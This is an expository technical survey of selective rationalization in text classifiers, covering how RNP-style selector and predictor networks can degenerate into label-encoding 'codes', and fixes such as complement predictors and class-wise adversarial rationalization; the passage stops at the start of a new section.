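# Degenerate rationales in models that select words and then predict from them

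## How a model selects words and then predicts, and how that can fail

Selective rationalization is a way to build text classifiers that show which words a decision is based on. One neural network, the selector (most papers call it the generator), picks a small part of the text. A second network, the predictor, receives only that part and outputs the label. The selected words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation of the label. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design, and later papers call its model RNP.

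The motive was practical, since people who act on a prediction, such as doctors, need some way to check its basis. Many explanation methods analyze a trained classifier from outside, and they can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the classifier did. In RNP, the explanation is the predictor's entire input, so the predictor cannot have used any words outside it. RNP also takes less annotation work, because the training data needs only labels and nobody has to mark the right words.

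Training rewards the word-selecting network and the predicting network only for correct labels. The two can therefore get labels right using words that don't explain them, a failure called degeneration.

### The RNP model

For example, a model may have to predict from a beer review whether the reviewer liked the beer's appearance. The review is a sequence X = (x₁, …, x_l) of l words, each represented by a vector of numbers. The label Y is 1 for a positive verdict and 0 for a negative one. The model works in four steps.

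1. The selector processes the whole review and gives each word a probability of being kept.
2. A random draw from these probabilities yields a binary mask M = (m₁, …, m_l), with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop".
3. Multiplying mask and text word by word gives the rationale, Z = M × X = (m₁x₁, …, m_l x_l). A dropped word becomes a vector of zeros.
4. The predictor turns Z into a probability for each label, P̂(Y|Z).

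The zeros in step 3 erase the dropped words but leave their places empty, so the predictor's input still shows where the kept words were in the review.

One loss trains both networks. It is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log P̂(Y|Z) over the training reviews, which is small when the predictor puts high probability on the correct label. Lei and colleagues used squared error because their labels were ratings on a continuous scale. Later papers split the ratings into two classes and switched to cross-entropy, which may have made the problem harder. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that ratings give the selector finer feedback and so leave less room for degenerate solutions. When they re-ran RNP on the ratings and let it keep 10% of the words, 90.1% of its selections fell in the right sentences, against 86.1% for the two-class version.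 The gap is modest and comes from a single dataset, but it is in the direction they expected.

With the loss alone, the selector could simply keep everything. Lei and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the mask:

Ω(M) = λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The first term counts the selected words, and the second counts the switches between keeping and dropping words, which penalizes fragmented selections. In a review of 100 words, a single block of 20 words from the middle has two switches, while 20 words scattered one by one have about 40. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each term. Later papers, including *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), replace the first term with the distance between the sparsity (the share of words selected) and a chosen target α, which penalizes selecting too little as much as selecting too much.

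A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful derivative, so Lei and colleagues sample a few masks and weight the gradient of each mask's log-probability by that mask's loss. Most later work instead uses Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the draw with a smooth random approximation so that ordinary backpropagation works.

The first results were good. For appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth), 96.3%, 95.1% and 80.2% of the words that RNP selected were in sentences about the right aspect. An attention model, which weights words instead of dropping them, scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% at about the same number of words. Lei and colleagues also plotted RNP's precision on the smell aspect during training. It was low for the first few epochs and then rose, but nothing in the loss guarantees that the two networks will improve as they did in those runs.

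### From low loss to high mutual information

The usual justification for training a selector on prediction loss comes from information theory. The mutual information between label and rationale is

I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which is the uncertainty about it before seeing any of the input. For two equally common classes, it is one bit. H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the rationale. The dataset fixes H(Y), so finding the rationale with the most information about the label means finding the one with the smallest H(Y|Z), subject to the limits on length and continuity. Papers in this field call this the maximum mutual information criterion.

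Nobody can compute H(Y|Z) directly, because it depends on the true distribution P(Y|Z). The predictor supplies an estimate, P̂(Y|Z). Adding and subtracting log P(Y|Z) inside the cross-entropy splits it in two, as Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) set out in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*:

−E[log P̂(Y|Z)] = −E[log P(Y|Z)] + E[log (P(Y|Z) / P̂(Y|Z))]
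= H(Y|Z) + D_KL(P(Y|Z) ‖ P̂(Y|Z))

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate lies from the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So the cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Y|Z), and a flexible enough predictor, trained to its optimum, brings it down to exactly that value. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, rely on this equality when they write the criterion as a training loss. Rearranged, it gives a guarantee:

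I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

With balanced classes and a loss of 0.2 bits, the rationale must carry at least 0.8 of the one bit there is to know. (This holds for the loss on the whole population of reviews. A predictor that memorises its training set can push the training loss lower than the rationale deserves.)

A low loss shows that the rationale Z is informative about the label, but a high loss does not show that Z is uninformative, because the predictor may not have learned to use a good rationale. Even a low loss does not show that the selected words themselves are informative. Mutual information includes information from both the words that remain and the choice of which words remain. The selector makes that choice after processing the entire review, so the choice can carry information about the label.

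### What the guarantee of exclusion covers

Advocates of the method often cite the property that an unselected word contributes nothing to the prediction, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. If the mask value m_t is 0, then m_t x_t is zero whatever the word was, so swapping that word for another leaves the predictor's input unchanged. Attention models don't guarantee this, because a word with a small weight still reaches the predictor and can change the output.

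The proof holds the mask fixed, however, and the mask depends on every word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with an invented review by someone disappointed that a film about the history of Iran is so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector can classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" then flips the prediction, although "Iran" was never in the rationale. The certificate is still valid because, given the mask, the predictor did not use the country, but the selector had already used it to determine the prediction.

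Excluding the other words therefore establishes which words the predictor received, but not why the selector chose them, so exclusion alone does not make the selected words a reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether masks reveal the model's decision in practice. They took trained models, discarded the text, and trained a new classifier to predict each model's decision from the mask's pattern of ones and zeros alone. For RNP, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news stories in four categories, where chance is 25%. On a three-class task about clinical trials it reached 33.5%, which is about chance. They note that this does not prove the predictor uses the pattern. A selector that chose words only for their meaning could produce the same result, for example if satisfied reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last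 sentence. The experiment does show that on some tasks the mask alone contains information about the decision, and the loss does not penalize the predictor for using it.

### A perfect score and an empty explanation

Yu and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the cleanest example of what can travel through that channel. Suppose that the full text always determines the label. The selector works the label out for itself, then keeps only the first word of the review when Y = 0 and only the last word when Y = 1:

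- Y = 0 gives Z = (x₁, 0, …, 0)
- Y = 1 gives Z = (0, …, 0, x_l)

Whenever the first place is filled, the label is certainly 0. Whenever the last place is filled, it is certainly 1. For every possible rationale z, one label has probability 1 and the other has probability 0, so

H(Y|Z) = −Σ_z P(z) · (1 · log 1 + 0 · log 0) = 0,

with the usual convention that 0 · log 0 is 0. The mutual information equals H(Y), which is as high as it can go. A predictor that checks which place is filled attains a cross-entropy of zero.

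The penalties do not help either. A one-word rationale is the shortest possible non-empty one, and a mask that starts or ends at the edge of the text has only one switch between selected and unselected words. If the target sparsity is 20%, the selector can keep the first fifth of the review for one label and the last fifth for the other, which meets the target with one switch. A meaningful phrase of the same length from the middle of the review has two switches, so the full training objective scores it slightly worse than the uninformative selection.

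The user sees a review classified as positive because of its final full stop. Every review has a first word and a last word, whatever its label. A feature like this, which is independent of the label in the original data, is a trivial pattern. It becomes informative only because the selector tends to choose it for one class. When the predictor can infer the label from which uninformative words were selected, or from their positions, the two networks share a communication code. The real evidence remains in the complement, the words that the selector left out.

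Such a code requires only that the selector can infer the label from the whole text, which any network strong enough to find good rationales can probably do. Codes also appear without anyone planting them. Yu and colleagues reported some in trained models in 2019, and *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a review with a negative verdict on aroma for which RNP selected a single hyphen and predicted the label correctly.

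Interlocking, which Yu and colleagues named in 2021, is a different fault that can occur without a code. For example, a review might have two sentences that bear on the label, one clearer than the other, and the selector might start with the weaker one. The predictor learns to use that sentence and does badly on the clearer one, which it has never been trained on. Switching would raise the loss, so the selector keeps choosing the weaker sentence. The selected words are real evidence, but the loss stays above its minimum, whereas a perfect code would bring it to the minimum.

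A third kind of misleading rationale comes from correlations already in the data, not from the selector. Chang and colleagues consider a beer's smell score, which tends to rise and fall with what the review says about palate and about the beer overall. In their worked example with binary variables, the sentences about smell, palate and the beer overall each agree with the label 90% of the time. Each leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the criterion does not favor the smell sentence. A classifier trained on whole reviews would also learn these correlations, but it could not learn the first-word code, which exists only once a selector starts dropping words.

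### The reviews and the measures

Most of the experiments use two collections of reviews. The first comes from BeerAdvocate, a website whose users rate a beer's appearance, smell (also called aroma), palate and taste, plus the beer overall, from 0 to 5 stars. It holds about 1.5 million reviews, averaging 145 words each. The ratings for different aspects have an average correlation of 63.5%, and the highest, between taste and overall, is 79.1%. To weaken this correlation, Lei and colleagues predicted each aspect's rating from the other four by linear regression and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors, which left 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They dropped taste because it remained too closely correlated with the overall score. Later papers mostly reuse these subsets and label ratings of up to 2 stars negative and 3 or more positive, discarding those in between. The second collection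 contains hotel reviews and covers location, service and cleanliness, with fewer than 3 stars labeled negative and more than 3 positive.

Each collection comes with a small test set in which people have marked the relevant words. The counts below come from Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Dataset | Training reviews per class | Annotated reviews, positive / negative | Share of words marked | Accuracy of always answering "positive" |
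|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% | 98.6% |
| Beer, aroma | 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% | 96.7% |
| Beer, palate | 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% | 97.5% |
| Hotel, location | 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% | 52.0% |
| Hotel, service | 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% | 50.5% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% | 49.5% |

Papers report the model's sparsity and its accuracy on the label, and then compare the words it selected with the words annotators marked. Precision is the share of selected words that are marked, and recall is the share of marked words that are selected. Rationale F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), and is the main figure most papers use to compare models.

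Accuracy alone is a poor measure of rationale quality. In the 2022 paper's runs, RNP classified 97.5% of the hotel service reviews correctly with a rationale F1 of 33.5, while on beer appearance it had 84.0% accuracy and an F1 of 72.3. Judged only by accuracy, the hotel model would seem better. A low F1 does not by itself prove that the selected words are a code for the label, since words outside the annotation can also be real evidence for it.

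Rationale F1 also has weaknesses. The beer annotators marked which aspect each sentence covers, not which words justify the score, so a selector that kept only the commas in the appearance sentence would have full precision. Sparsity also limits F1. A model that selects 10% of the words where annotators marked 18.5% cannot exceed a recall of 54% or an F1 of about 70. Papers do not all compute F1 the same way, either. For RNP on appearance, Yu and colleagues report a precision of 83.9, a recall of 71.2 and an F1 of 72.8, although the harmonic mean of the first two is 77.0. Presumably they computed F1 for each review and then averaged. Baseline results also vary between papers. RNP's F1 on palate is 65.5 at 13.4% sparsity in the 2022 paper, and 51.2 at 15.4% sparsity in Liu and colleagues' study of cross-entropy. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons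 across papers.

The beer training sets are balanced, but the annotated sets are almost entirely positive, as the last column of the table shows. On appearance, a program that ignored the text and always answered "positive" would score 98.6%, while RNP scored 84.0%. RNP made about 150 errors on the 936 annotated appearance reviews. Since only 13 of those reviews are negative, at least 137 of the errors were positive reviews that it called negative.

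This skew hides how a model handles negative reviews. Misclassifying all 13 would lower accuracy by 1.4 points. The rationale scores are just as insensitive to negative reviews, which matters more because a selector can signal which of two classes a review belongs to by choosing meaningless tokens for only one class. It could keep sensible phrases in positive reviews and a lone hyphen in negative ones, and the predictor could then separate the classes perfectly. That selector would lose only about 1.4% of its recall on the annotated appearance reviews, but about half on the hotel sets, where the classes are nearly equal in size.

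## A selector that knows the label, and a third network that reads the leftover words

The first-word code is a constructed example, but *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also describes a trained model in which a code seems to have formed. The paper proposes two changes to RNP. The first gives the selector a prediction of the label, which raises accuracy but also makes codes easier to form. The second adds a network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out, and the selector loses reward when that network succeeds.

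### Color words as a code

For their demonstration, Yu and colleagues extracted the passages about appearance from the beer reviews, using markers such as "appearance:" that many reviewers type before each aspect. They labeled scores above the midpoint positive and trained RNP with a penalty for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. A classifier trained on the full passages reached 82.3% accuracy, RNP reached 76.4%, and the paper's method reached 80.4%.

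RNP tended to select color words. One positive review praises a dark beer for its big head of foam and the thick traces the foam leaves on the glass. RNP selected "dark-brown/black color", while the new method selected "huge tan" and "thick lacing". A negative review compares the beer to swamp water. RNP selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and the word "no" twice, while the new method selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

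Color words can encode the label because most of these passages name a color, and many name two, one for the beer and one for the foam. Suppose training has split the colors into two groups, with brown and amber standing for "positive" and yellow and white for "negative". A review describes an amber beer with white foam. If the rest of the text is favorable, the selector keeps "amber", and if it is unfavorable, the selector keeps "white". Both words are in the review either way, so neither is evidence about the verdict, but the predictor receives only the selected word and can infer the label from it. The code fails when a review names only colors from the wrong group, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy from 82.3% to 76.4%. Yu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the code fitted the training data but generalized badly.

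The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that drinkers may just prefer the look of dark beers, making "yellow" weak but real evidence. Comparing how well color words predict the label in the full text and in the rationale would help distinguish the two explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg later made a similar comparison for punctuation. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's decision from counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, plus the length of the text. On film reviews, it was right 51.2% of the time with counts from the full text and 57.8% with counts from RNP's rationales. On news stories, the figures were 41.4% and 46.8%. The selection had therefore made these features more informative about the decision than they were in the full text.

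### Giving the selector a predicted label

Yu and colleagues thought that RNP's selector performs poorly partly because it has to learn from the predictor's loss both what the label is and which words support it. Their introspective selector separates these two tasks.

1. A classifier, trained beforehand on full texts, outputs the most probable label, ỹ(X) = argmax p̃(y|X).
2. A second network receives the text together with ỹ(X) and outputs the mask M.

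The implementation converts the predicted label ỹ into a vector, which sets the starting state of the recurrent network that marks the words. The selector never receives the true label. Since ỹ is computed from the text, the mask still depends only on the text, and anything that holds for selectors in general also holds for this one.

The accuracy gain comes from using the rationale to transmit ỹ. If the rationale does this without error, the predictor can match the classifier, regardless of which words are selected. On the full reviews, which cover several aspects of the beer, a classifier with access to every word predicted appearance with 87.59% accuracy. The introspective selector reached 87.10% with a tenth of the words and 87.50% with a fifth, compared with 82.05% and 83.88% for RNP.

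By the same argument, codes become easier, because a code requires a selector that can infer the label, and here a separate classifier supplies the label. The precision of the selected words fell from 86.14% to 68.37% at the 10% setting, and recall fell from 79.98% to 59.63% at the 20% setting. From the swamp-water review, this selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no". The paper acknowledges that introspection makes degeneration worse unless something controls the unselected words.

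In the example of the film about Iran, the selector predicted a label before it selected the words, a sequence that Jacovi and Goldberg call "predict, select, predict". Introspection builds that first prediction into the model, so even sensible words are selected after a label has been predicted.

Selecting for a predicted label can also exaggerate the evidence for it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that when a method explains an existing classifier by picking features that support the predicted class, for some inputs those features make the class look more probable than the full input does. Their clearest example is of a method that uses the true label, but the mechanism is the same. A patient's discharge note supports a 55% chance of readmission to hospital. If the method leaves out "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

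If a selector that infers the label well can form a code more easily, stronger selectors should degenerate more often, and some evidence suggests they do. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports more severe degeneration with large pretrained networks such as BERT. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that RNP's rationale F1 on beer appearance is 72.3 with a small recurrent network and 14.7 with BERT. Codes may not be the only cause, though. Liu and colleagues call the obstacles to using pretrained models here "mysterious" and report that results change a great deal with the training settings.

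### A predictor for the complement

The second change is a third network, the complement predictor. It receives Zᶜ = (1 − M) × X, the text with the rationale blanked out, and learns to predict the label from it. Yu and colleagues derive it from three conditions that a good rationale should meet:

- **Sufficiency:** P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X). The rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does.
- **Comprehensiveness:** H(Y|Zᶜ) ≥ H(Y|Z) + h. The complement leaves more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, by at least a margin h.
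- **Compactness:** Σ m_t ≤ s and Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}| ≤ c. The rationale has at most s words, and the mask switches at most c times.

The first-word code satisfies sufficiency and compactness. It fails comprehensiveness because the complement contains every word but one and so still determines the label. Comprehensiveness requires the label's entropy given the complement to exceed its entropy given the rationale by a margin h, but both are about zero.

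Researchers still use these conditions, for example in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025). "Comprehensiveness" is now also the name of a score for explanations of a single prediction, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces to DeYoung and colleagues. It measures how much the model's score for the class it originally predicted drops when the rationale is deleted from the input. If the model's score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.5. This measure tests one fixed model on an altered text, whereas the 2019 condition concerns what any network could learn from the leftover words across a whole dataset.

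To turn comprehensiveness into a loss, let L_p be the predictor's cross-entropy on the rationale and L_c the complement predictor's cross-entropy on the complement. The selector pays

L_g = max(L_p − L_c + h, 0).

Suppose that L_p is 0.2 bits and h is 0.3. If the complement predictor's loss, L_c, is only 0.1, the selector's penalty is 0.4. The penalty falls to zero once L_c reaches 0.5, and raising L_c further has no effect. The complement can therefore keep some information about the label without penalty, and h determines how much.

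The selector minimizes L_p + λ_g L_g + λ_s L_s + λ_c L_cont, where L_s penalizes selections of more than s words and L_cont penalizes more than c switches. The paper writes L_cont as L_c, which is also its symbol for the complement predictor's loss. The last term in the objective is only the continuity penalty. Reading it as the complement predictor's loss would wrongly imply that the selector is rewarded for helping that predictor.

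The complement predictor is trained to lower L_c and the selector is rewarded for raising it, so the two compete, while the selector and the predictor still cooperate. Yu and colleagues trained the selector by policy gradient, the sampling method that Lei and colleagues used, and kept its reward bounded by replacing both cross-entropies with accuracies. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) includes the model with and without introspection among its baselines and reports that both versions were unstable, which it attributes to the policy gradient.

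### An independent precursor

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had already added a network of this kind to RNP. Yu and colleagues learned of it late and acknowledged it in a revision. Carton and colleagues used the network for a different purpose, to find every personal attack in a Wikipedia comment. One insult is enough to classify a comment, but a moderator may need to see all of them. The selector's extra penalty is the squared difference between the second predictor's output on the complement and its output on an empty text. With this penalty, recall against words marked by human annotators rose from 0.49 to 0.58, and precision stayed at 0.48.

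Carton and colleagues also noticed that the complement has gaps where the rationale used to be. In their task, gaps mean that the selector found an attack, so the second predictor could detect attacks by detecting gaps. To stop gaps from indicating the label, they sorted each training batch by label and gave about half of the comments the mask of a comment from the opposite end of the list.

The 2019 model has no such step, and for its purpose the gaps may be useful. The rationale and the complement both show where the mask is 0 and where it is 1. If a selector signals the label by position alone, as in the first-word code, the complement predictor can use the signal as easily as the predictor can. L_c then falls, which penalizes the selector. Swapping masks would remove this check.

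### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 1 of the 2019 paper states that a selection rule meeting all three conditions is a global optimum of the selector's loss. The proof takes the terms one at a time:

1. With ideal predictors, L_p equals H(Y|Z) and L_c equals H(Y|Zᶜ).
2. The rationale is computed from the text, so H(Y|Z) cannot be lower than H(Y|X). The two are equal exactly when the rationale is sufficient.
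3. L_g is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the comprehensiveness condition holds.
4. The two length penalties are zero exactly when the rationale is compact.

A rule that meets every condition minimizes each term and therefore their sum. (The printed proof has some signs reversed, but the argument works with the usual signs.) If such a rule exists, every other global optimum also meets the conditions, because breaking any of them leaves a term above its minimum.

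The theorem assumes that such a rule exists. The complement leaves at most H(Y) of uncertainty about the label, so the conditions are compatible only if h ≤ H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the information the full text carries about the label. Repetition causes a harder problem. Suppose ten sentences in a review each reveal the verdict and the length limit allows two. Any selection leaves at least eight sentences that determine the label, so no selection is comprehensive. The optimum is then a compromise that depends on the weights λ, and the theorem does not describe it.

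The theorem also does not address training. A loss can have an excellent global optimum that gradient steps rarely reach, and Yu and colleagues make this point about RNP in their 2021 paper on interlocking. Adding a third network whose objective opposes the selector's does not obviously make the optimum easier to reach. The selector was also trained with a reward that used accuracies, so the theorem describes a slightly different objective.

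A more basic gap is that the conditions constrain what the rationale contains, not what the predictor uses. A selector could always keep the right sentence and add a comma if the review is positive or a full stop if it is negative. The rationale would be sufficient, the complement would lack the evidence, and one extra mark may well fit within the limits. Even if the complement predictor forced the sentence into the rationale, the predictor can still ignore it and rely on the punctuation.

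### Results on reviews, relations and questions

The results for the appearance aspect of the full beer reviews are as follows.

| Model | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Accuracy, 20% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
| RNP | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| RNP + complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 84.25 | 85.16 |
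| Introspective selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |
| Introspective + complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 86.86 | 79.40 |

Adding the complement predictor to the introspective selector raised precision by 17 points and recall by almost 20, while accuracy fell by less than one point. This is strong evidence that the introspective selector had been relying on poor words and that controlling the complement corrected most of the problem.

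The case for adding the complement predictor to plain RNP is weaker. Recall rose by 5 points, to the highest in the table, but precision rose by only 0.4, and the paper gives no measure of variation across repeated runs. The full model, with both changes, matches RNP on the quality of the selected words and beats it by 3 to 4 points on accuracy.

Three further experiments measured how well a network could predict from the complement. One used the short appearance passages, with about eight words selected. Another used SemEval 2010 Task 8, in which a model chooses among 19 classes of relation, such as cause and effect, between two marked nouns in a sentence. The last used AskUbuntu, in which a model finds questions similar to a given one on a technical forum. Its score is mean average precision (MAP), which is high when the relevant questions rank near the top. Each cell gives the score from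 the rationale, then the score from the complement.

| Model | Beer, appearance passages (accuracy) | Relations (accuracy) | AskUbuntu (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything selected | 87.1 / 51.3 | 77.8 / 4.9 | 51.55 / 38.97 |
| Random selection | 74.3 / 83.1 | 51.8 / 64.9 | not reported |
| RNP | 81.4 / 74.6 | 73.5 / 36.8 | 43.64 / 47.84 |
| RNP + complement predictor | 82.9 / 73.2 | 75.0 / 30.9 | 48.58 / 46.13 |
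| Introspective selector | 87.0 / 85.8 | 75.2 / 56.6 | 45.08 / 49.27 |
| Introspective + complement predictor | 85.3 / 73.6 | 76.2 / 29.1 | 48.55 / 48.37 |

The full model did best on relation classification, where accuracy rose slightly and complement accuracy fell by almost half. Yu and colleagues had expected RNP to show few visible failures on this task, because 19 classes give the selector more feedback than two, but they still found quite a few. In a sentence about bird flu viruses that cause human infections, RNP left out "infections", one of the two nouns whose relation it had to name. This omission makes the rationale a poor explanation, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the selected words are a code for the label.

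On AskUbuntu the complement barely changed. With the full model it scored 48.37, close to the rationale's 48.55 and far above the 38.97 for an empty complement. Yu and colleagues point out that these questions contain more informative words than a 20% selection can include, a case that Theorem 1 excludes by assumption. They also suspect that training stopped too early. The rationales still became better inputs for the task, raising MAP by 4.9 points for RNP and 3.5 for the introspective selector.

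Finally, two people who had not written the paper read appearance passages with the rationale replaced by asterisks. They guessed the sentiment, then said whether the remaining words were enough to tell. The guess came first because people tend to answer "unknown" to save time when they can. They answered "unknown" for 54.0% of the passages with the full model and 43.5% with RNP, a statistically significant difference. Their guesses were correct 58.0% of the time with the full model and 63.5% with RNP. The full model therefore leaves less evidence that people can recognize. The test doesn't show which of the two changes was responsible, because nobody judged RNP with the complement predictor alone.

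### Complement accuracy as a sign of degeneration

If the rationale consists of uninformative words, the real evidence is still in the leftover words (the complement), so high complement accuracy is a warning sign. The clearest case is the introspective selector on the appearance passages. A network predicting from the words this selector left over was right 85.8% of the time, compared with 87.1% for the full text and 83.1% for the leftovers of a random selection. The selector removed less evidence than random selection did, yet its rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, which is hard to explain unless its choice of words encoded the label.

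With the complement predictor, the figure fell to 73.6%, a clear improvement but still far above the 51.3% for an empty complement. Part of the fall may come from how the authors measured it. For the models without a complement predictor, they trained a separate network on the leftover words after fixing the selector. For the others, they appear to report the score of the complement predictor itself, which was trained while the selector kept changing. A new network trained on the final complements might score higher.

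By the same measure, plain RNP was hardly degenerate on these passages. Its complement accuracy was 74.6%, only one point above the full model's. This fits poorly with the color-word demonstration, which used the same kind of text but different labels and limits. The two models also differ more clearly in the human test than in the networks' results.

High complement accuracy does not prove there is a code. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) describes rationales marked by people, which covered about 4% of each clinical report on average. Models trained only on those words did far worse than models trained on the leftover text. The human annotators were not signaling a label to a network, so the leftover text must have worked better because short rationales leave out plenty of other evidence. The warning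 sign is therefore high complement accuracy together with a rationale that predicts much better than its words should. Low complement accuracy does not prove that an explanation is good either, as the example of the right sentence with an added comma shows.

### Words that merely correlate with the label

A comprehensive rationale can include more words than are needed to justify the label. Any word that helps to predict the label, for whatever reason, lowers L_c if it stays in the complement, so training pushes the selector to include it. Yu and colleagues give an example from their results, a sentence about someone who spent a year working for a software company to pay off college loans. The task is to recognize that the company produces the software. RNP selected "a software company to", while the full model selected "working for a software company" and also "loans". Yu and colleagues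 concede that "software" and "company" would have been enough. They suggest that words like "working" correlate with the relation in this dataset, and that their model will select such words.

How serious this is depends on the margin h. In a worked example by Liu and colleagues, the smell sentence of a beer review agrees with the smell label 90% of the time. The taste sentence agrees with it 75.6% of the time, but only because good brands tend to do well on both. If the selector keeps just the smell sentence, the rationale leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label and the complement leaves 0.80, a gap of 0.33. That gap is large enough if h = 0.3. If h = 0.4, the selector has to add the taste sentence, which raises the gap to 0.53. A smaller h lets the selector leave out text that is merely correlated with the label, but also more of the real evidence.

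Chang and colleagues, the same four researchers who wrote the 2019 paper, pursued this objection in 2020. They added a comma or a full stop to film reviews so that the mark correlated with the label, and RNP selected it in 78% of the test reviews. They left the model with the complement predictor out of this comparison because any mark left in the complement would reveal the label, so the model would "obviously fail". They also tested both models on beer reviews chosen for strong correlations between aspects, using three aspects and three rationale lengths. The model with the complement predictor had a higher rationale F1 than RNP in six of the nine cases and a lower one in three. It scored 14.0 against RNP's 29.3 for appearance with 30 selected words, but 32.6 against 20.3 for aroma with 10 words. The two models used different gradient methods, so the complement predictor may not account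 for all of these differences, but it did not consistently protect against correlated words.

Liu and colleagues responded in 2023 by requiring only that the leftover words add nothing once the rationale is known, or P(Y|Z) = P(Y|X). The smell sentence passes this test without the taste sentence. But the equation is the same as the 2019 sufficiency condition, and the first-word code passes it too. Any protection their model has from codes must come from another part of the design, probably from training the same predictor on full texts as well.

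Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, instead trained the selector on the complement alone. They maximize the divergence between P(Y|X) and P(Y|Zᶜ), which is how much the prediction changes when the rationale is removed. In the beer example, removing only the taste sentence changes nothing, because the smell sentence already contains all the text's information about the label. Removing only the smell sentence adds 0.33 bits of uncertainty. The criterion therefore treats the taste sentence as noise only while the smell sentence is in the complement. Removing both adds 0.53 bits, so the selector again does better by taking both, and only the length limit prevents it.

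With ideal predictors, this divergence averages H(Y|Zᶜ) − H(Y|X), and the second term depends only on the data. Maximizing the divergence therefore pushes the selector in the same direction as the complement predictor of 2019, but without the margin. The important difference is that the selector's reward no longer depends on predictions made from the rationale, so the selector would gain nothing by using a code. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this selector had a higher rationale F1 than RNP on all six beer and hotel datasets at each of three selection lengths. On beer palate with about 10% of the words selected, it scored 63.5 against 52.4. The result tables do not include the accuracy of predictions made from those rationales.

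## One selector for each class, competing to convince a judge

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced class-wise adversarial rationalization (CAR), which uses competition to discourage communication codes. It adds a second selector, which is rewarded for producing the same rationales from texts with the opposite label. If the first selector uses a full stop to signal "positive", the second can select one from every negative review, so the full stop soon stops distinguishing the two classes.

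CAR was also meant to select a separate rationale for each class. RNP makes one selection per text, but many reviews contain both praise and complaints. In CAR, a rationale for the text's true class is called factual, and one for any other class is called counterfactual. In a positive hotel review, the praise would be the factual rationale and the complaints the counterfactual one.

### Three players for each class

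For the class "positive" (Y = 1), the players are:

- **The factual selector** works on positive reviews and selects evidence for "positive".
- **The opposing selector** works on negative reviews and also selects evidence for "positive".
- **The discriminator** receives only a rationale Z and outputs d(Z), the probability that it came from the factual selector and therefore from a positive review.

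Writing Z_f for a factual rationale and Z_c for one from the opposing selector, the discriminator minimizes

−P(Y=1) · E[log d(Z_f) | Y=1] − P(Y=0) · E[log(1 − d(Z_c)) | Y=0].

The factual selector maximizes E[d(Z_f) | Y=1], and the opposing selector maximizes E[d(Z_c) | Y=0]. The usual penalties for fragmented selections and for missing the target length apply to both. The theory also allows other increasing functions of d, including the logarithms used in generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce imitations and another to detect them. Chang and colleagues used d itself because training converged well with it.

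The two selectors have the same kind of reward but compete with each other. If the classes are balanced and the discriminator is optimal, their rewards add up to 1, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

A second trio does the same for "negative", with the roles of the reviews reversed. That makes six players, but Chang and colleagues train only three networks: one selector for each class and one discriminator for both. The positive-class selector plays both the factual and the opposing role, depending on the review's true label, which is attached to every word vector. The discriminator receives the class that the rationale is supposed to support. One reviewer, in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), wished that the paper had made the reduction to three networks explicit and simplified the formulation.

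### Selecting without a label

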